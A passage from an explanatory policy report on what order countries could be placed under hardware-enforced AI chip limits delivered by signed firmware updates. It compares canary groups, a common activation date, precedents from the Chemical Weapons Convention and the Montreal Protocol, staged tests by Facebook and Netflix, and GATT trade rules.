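- Each approver could keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates every signature and refuses to sign two versions that would be valid at once. Researchers would still have to work out the details.

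The last remedy would also block an ordinary staged rollout. Approvers could avoid this by putting both limits in a single update, along with a list of chips and the date the new limit applies to each. Every chip would then run the same version, so the signing processor would not block the rollout. Anyone could also see from the schedule which country was getting extra time.

The list would have to identify individual chips rather than places, or an operator could escape the limit by shipping its machines to a country where the limit takes effect later. Even then, operators could still rent chips that the limit did not yet cover.

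### An order that targets one country

States could also use the order of restrictions against a rival. Aarne and Petrie warn that in a voting system, states with enough votes could pass a ruleset that slows a type of chip used mainly by one other state. They might do this over a political dispute, or to force a leading developer to share its technology. No clear mechanism could guarantee neutral rules, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto.

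Suppose three blocs of countries have 60, 30 and 10 votes, and an update needs two-thirds of the total. The largest bloc can pass an update with the help of either of the others. The two smaller blocs can block an update only by voting together, and even together they can't pass one.

The order of a rollout could target a country without a discriminatory rule. Engineers have a legitimate reason to test one chip model at a time, because firmware differs between models. But if most chips of the first model are in one country, that country is restricted first. Approvers could make this visible by publishing each country's share of the chips in each stage of the rollout before they vote.

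### Three blocs and a canary group of 10,000 chips

Suppose the example fleet of 100,000 chips is split among the three blocs, which have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000. Approvers want a canary group of 10,000 chips for the rule that halves the speed of training jobs on more than 5,000 chips. In the table, the group includes one 6,000-chip training job wherever there is room for it.

| Canary group | Share of the bloc's chips in the group | Room for a job that triggers the rule? | Capacity lost |
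|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest bloc alone | 100% | Yes | 30% of the smallest bloc's |
| Middle bloc alone | 33% | Yes | 10% of the middle bloc's |
| Largest bloc alone | 17% | Yes | 5% of the largest bloc's |
| 10% of each bloc | 10% | Only on the largest bloc's 6,000 chips | 5% of the largest bloc's |

Restricting only the smallest bloc first would put all of its chips under an untested rule. If a fault stopped those chips, the bloc would have no others to use.

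If each bloc contributes 10% of its chips, the canary group contains 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 chips from the three blocs, which preserves the balance in the number of chips under the new rule. But only the 6,000 can run a job above the trigger, so the chips from the other two blocs test little more than whether the update installs safely. The actual loss of computing capacity also falls entirely on the largest bloc, as it would if that bloc had supplied the whole canary group.

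A lower trigger would spread the loss across the blocs. Suppose the trigger is 500 chips and each bloc runs a training job on 60% of its canary chips, or 3,600, 1,800 and 600 chips. All three jobs exceed the trigger, so they run at half speed and each bloc loses 3% of its capacity. This is fair between the blocs, but it has the drawbacks of any lowered threshold.

The blocs could instead send their 10% to one jointly supervised cluster, which could host a 6,000-chip job. No published proposal includes this. If the cluster ran only test jobs, each bloc would lose a full 10% of its capacity during the test. Few countries would want to run secret or commercially valuable training there, so the test would show how the chips behave but little about how operators respond.

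### One activation date for everyone

The main alternative is for approvers to install the update ring by ring without a binding limit, then switch on the real limit everywhere on the same date. Crashes and other installation faults would appear in the first rings, and no country would lose capacity before its rivals.

The activation date can also prevent late installers from continuing under the old rule. If approvers stop renewing the old version, its last copy will expire within its three-month lifetime. An activation date on day 100 would therefore leave no chip working under the old rule, provided nobody had secretly extended the old version. Approvers would need to renew the new version once before that date.

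On the activation date, code that slows real jobs would run for the first time in every country at once, which is the risk that staging was meant to remove. The Google outage of June 2025 that Willison documents began in the same way. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of outage reports for Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services. If a bug in a chip rule crashed every job it limited, the example fleet would lose both of its 6,000-chip jobs, or 12% of its capacity, on the same day. A staged release would have exposed the bug after one job crashed.

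Starting the rule everywhere on the same date also removes the comparison group. Engineers could compare each cluster only with its own past, and operators everywhere would have had the same warning to rush to finish their training before the rule began. That warning would affect blocs differently, because a bloc with 60,000 chips can move far more machines onto a large training run than a bloc with 10,000.

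Approvers could reduce these risks by tightening the limit for everyone in the same 10%, 25% and 50% steps as before, with an activation date for each. A crash could still hit every country at the first step, but a limit that cut too deeply would probably do less damage.

Another option is to restrict the blocs in quick succession. If the last of the three blocs is restricted two weeks after the first, a 6,000-chip job there gains 84,000 chip-days over the same job in the first bloc. If the delay is two days, it gains only 12,000. Two days is still long enough to notice if jobs are crashing.

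### How two treaties chose an order

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because no country wanted to destroy its weapons while its rivals kept theirs. *A. Declarations*, from the OPCW, which oversees the convention, contains rules meant to provide "undiminished security during the destruction period" and time to gain experience. Each country had to destroy set percentages of its own stock of the most dangerous category of weapons. The table applies the same percentages to the three blocs' chips.

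| Deadline after the convention took effect | Share of the stock destroyed | Same share of the three blocs' chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1% | 600, 300 and 100 |
| 5 years | 20% | 12,000, 6,000 and 2,000 |
| 7 years | 45% | 27,000, 13,500 and 4,500 |
| 10 years | 100% | 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 |

The small first step works for weapons because a country can destroy one shell at a time and check the result. Applying the 5,000-chip rule to 1% of each bloc's chips would have no effect. At 20%, the two larger blocs could test the rule, but the smallest would have to wait until the last step. Approvers could instead apply the percentages to how strict the limit is, as in the stepped activation described above, so that every country would slow its large jobs by the same fraction at the same time.

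The convention's deadlines also discourage delay. A country had to begin destroying these weapons within two years of the convention taking effect for that country, but it had to finish within ten years of the convention first taking effect. A country that joined three years late therefore had seven years to finish. Countries could request more time to meet an intermediate deadline, but they still had to meet the next one in full. The final deadline could be extended by at most five years, with a progress report every 90 days. A chip agreement could likewise set a fixed date for the full limit, so that a country that joined late would have less time to adapt.

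The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted richer countries first. UNEP's *Article 5*, in the 1987 text, let a developing country delay compliance by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". To qualify, the country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year, and it could not exceed that level during the delay.

If a small bloc had a later deadline but no limit on how many chips it could have, developers elsewhere could move their large training runs there. A ceiling of 10,000 chips would prevent this while letting the bloc keep the chips it already had.

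The Montreal Protocol shows how a baseline can reward growth. The parties agreed on the text in 1987, but developing countries could use their average consumption in 1995–1997 as the starting point for later cuts. A country that consumed more in those years could get a higher starting point, up to a ceiling. Approvers who base a bloc's allowance on past computing should therefore choose a period that ended before they announced the rule.

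Later versions of Article 5 added conditions and more timetables. In the current text published by UNEP, developing countries' compliance depends on receiving the promised money and technology. A country that doesn't receive enough can notify the other parties, and they suspend non-compliance procedures against it until they meet to decide what to do. For hydrofluorocarbons, a group of cooling gases, one timetable for developing countries begins in 2024 and another in 2028.

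The Montreal Protocol's reasons for giving some countries a ten-year delay apply only partly to chips. A country with few chips contributes little to the risks of large-scale training, just as a country with few refrigerators contributed little to ozone damage. But ozone damage built up over decades, whereas one large training run might create the danger a chip rule is meant to prevent. A ten-year delay would also make no sense for an update that expires in three months.

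### When companies tested on small countries

Companies have often introduced changes in smaller or poorer countries first, the opposite of the Montreal Protocol's order. In October 2017, Facebook moved posts from news outlets, businesses and public figures from the main feed to a separate one in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. Outlets could return to the main feed by buying advertisements. Fortune (2017) described the six as smaller countries and reported that the test would probably last for months.

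The losses fell mainly on publishers, who had not agreed to take part. According to Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017), traffic fell by 66% at the Guatemalan news site Soy502 and by 57% at the magazine Nómada. The head of the Cambodian site Khmerload learned of the test from press coverage two days after it began. Facebook gave no specific reason for choosing these countries, several of which had recently been through political turmoil. A Serbian editor called Serbia an "unwilling laboratory" in an article summarised in Benton Institute's *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg*.

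Facebook ended its Explore Feed test in March 2018. Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, reported in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (2018) that people were less satisfied with what they saw and that having two feeds did not help them connect with friends and family. He also acknowledged complaints that the test had made important information harder to find and that Facebook had explained it badly. Facebook changed how it chose places for tests as a result.

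Khmerload's head proposed testing a change on part of a country's population before releasing it globally. This suits a social network, which can change each person's feed separately. For chips, it has the same difficulty as taking 10% of each bloc.

Netflix's limits on password sharing are a closer parallel, because the company meant to take away something customers were already using. In March 2022, Netflix announced a test in Chile, Costa Rica and Peru that let subscribers pay extra to share an account with up to two people outside their household. It promised to study the results there before changing anything elsewhere. Fortune (2022) noted that password sharing was particularly common in Latin America, which gave Netflix a reason to test there apart from the countries' size. But Ledgard's *Netflix cracks down on password sharing* reports that the region also brought in the least revenue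 per user, and that Netflix left out its largest markets there, Brazil and Mexico.

Netflix's early results were messy. Bove (2022), in *Netflix has warned about a crackdown on password sharing*, cites interviews by the news site Rest of World with more than a dozen users. Some had never heard of the new policy, some kept sharing without consequences, and others had cancelled. A Netflix representative admitted that even customer service staff were unsure how to explain the change. The equivalent problems for a chip rule would be failing to restrict some customers it covers and failing to explain the rule clearly to them. It is better to find both problems before the rule reaches most customers.

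Netflix then tried a different version in five more Latin American countries, and in early 2023 it extended its limits on account sharing to Canada, New Zealand, Spain and Portugal. Netflix executive Greg Peters said the new launches were "directionally consistent" with Latin America (Insider Monkey, *Netflix, Inc. (NASDAQ:NFLX) Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). Some customers cancelled at first, but membership and revenue then grew as people who had been borrowing accounts opened their own.

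Results in the small markets had correctly shown the direction of the effect, but Netflix used Canada to estimate its size in the United States. It called Canada "a reliable predictor for the U.S." in a letter quoted in Playback's *Netflix gives update on paid sharing strategy in Q1 results*. Trying a chip rule in a small country without large training jobs might not show even the direction of its effect, because the limit would never constrain anyone there.

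### Arguments for each order

The best argument for starting with small states is that a fault would affect fewer machines and engineers could repair it before it spread. But even if the fault affected only a small share of the world's chips, it would affect a large share of the smallest bloc's chips in the three-bloc example. Small states may also have had no say in the rule. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of them act together as one approver, which would at least allow them to refuse. Testing in such a group first could be reasonable if it volunteered, already ran large computing jobs and received compensation.

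Starting with the states that wrote the rule is easier to defend, for the same reasons as starting with the rule-makers' own machines. If the largest bloc helped write it, that bloc can host a real test by giving up 5% of its capacity. It would still have 1.9 times as much computing as the middle bloc, down from 2 times.

One possible objection is that even a small loss of computing capacity helps a rival, but a short test would limit the loss. For the test to be very useful, the countries restricted first would still need an outside judge and large training jobs of their own.

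Restricting every country by an equal share at each stage comes closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention's principle of "undiminished security", and no country has to trust another to take its turn later. Covering an equal share of each country's chips fails for a rule that applies only above a high threshold. Tightening the limit by equal steps in every country avoids that problem, but it leaves no unrestricted countries to compare against.

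Rotation is riskier for countries than for firms, because a country that is restricted first this year has little assurance that its rival will go first next year. The rival could veto the update when its turn comes. Even if the rival keeps its promise, a few weeks' advantage at a critical point in AI development may be worth more than the same advantage a year later.

The safest sequence is probably to install the rule everywhere with a non-binding limit, run it at the full limit for a few days in one large cluster owned by those who wrote it, and then activate it in all countries on the same date, tightening the limit in steps. The trial in the cluster would test the code on real jobs before other countries depended on it. This plan still requires reliable evidence of which version each country's chips are running. Ansari finds that the hardware tools most needed to verify treaties are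 also the least developed, and lists concerns about national sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through computing power.

### Would trade law allow an unequal order?

A country in an early ring could complain that a country in a later ring was getting better treatment. The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1947) contains a most-favoured-nation rule. If a member gives an advantage to a product "originating in or destined for" one country, it must immediately give the same advantage to like products coming from or going to all other members. The rule covers customs duties and import and export regulations. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists a second principle alongside it, national treatment, which bars members from treating imported goods worse than their own.

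Whether these rules apply depends on how a government imposes the limit. If it allowed unrestricted chips to be exported to one country but required the limit on identical chips for another, the most-favoured-nation rule would probably apply. Limiting one foreign chip model at home, but not similar chips, could breach either rule. The argument that the rules apply is weaker when an update limits chips exported years ago, because the restriction is no longer clearly connected with exporting them. Choosing the order of countries by lottery might not help, since a country drawn first would still be treated worse.

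GATT also has exceptions, including one in Article XX for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A member may not apply these measures in a way that discriminates arbitrarily between countries where the same conditions prevail. A government that relied on this exception would need a good reason to restrict some countries before others, such as that the only computing jobs that could test the rule run in those countries. The small size of a country's market would be a poor reason.

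The security exception in Article XXI is broader. It lets a member take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as when trade supplies a military or during an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel accepted Russia's use of this defence for its restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, but held that panels can check whether such an emergency exists. A government could therefore use the exception more easily to justify restricting chips that supply a rival's military than to justify a general rule on AI safety.

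Approvers could avoid most of these disputes by setting a common activation date, because no country would then get extra time. A treaty specifying the order in which countries are restricted would also reduce disputes among its signatories, but other GATT members could still complain. GATT covers only goods, so a dispute about renting computing capacity across borders would fall under a separate services agreement, which has its own most-favoured-nation rule and security exception.
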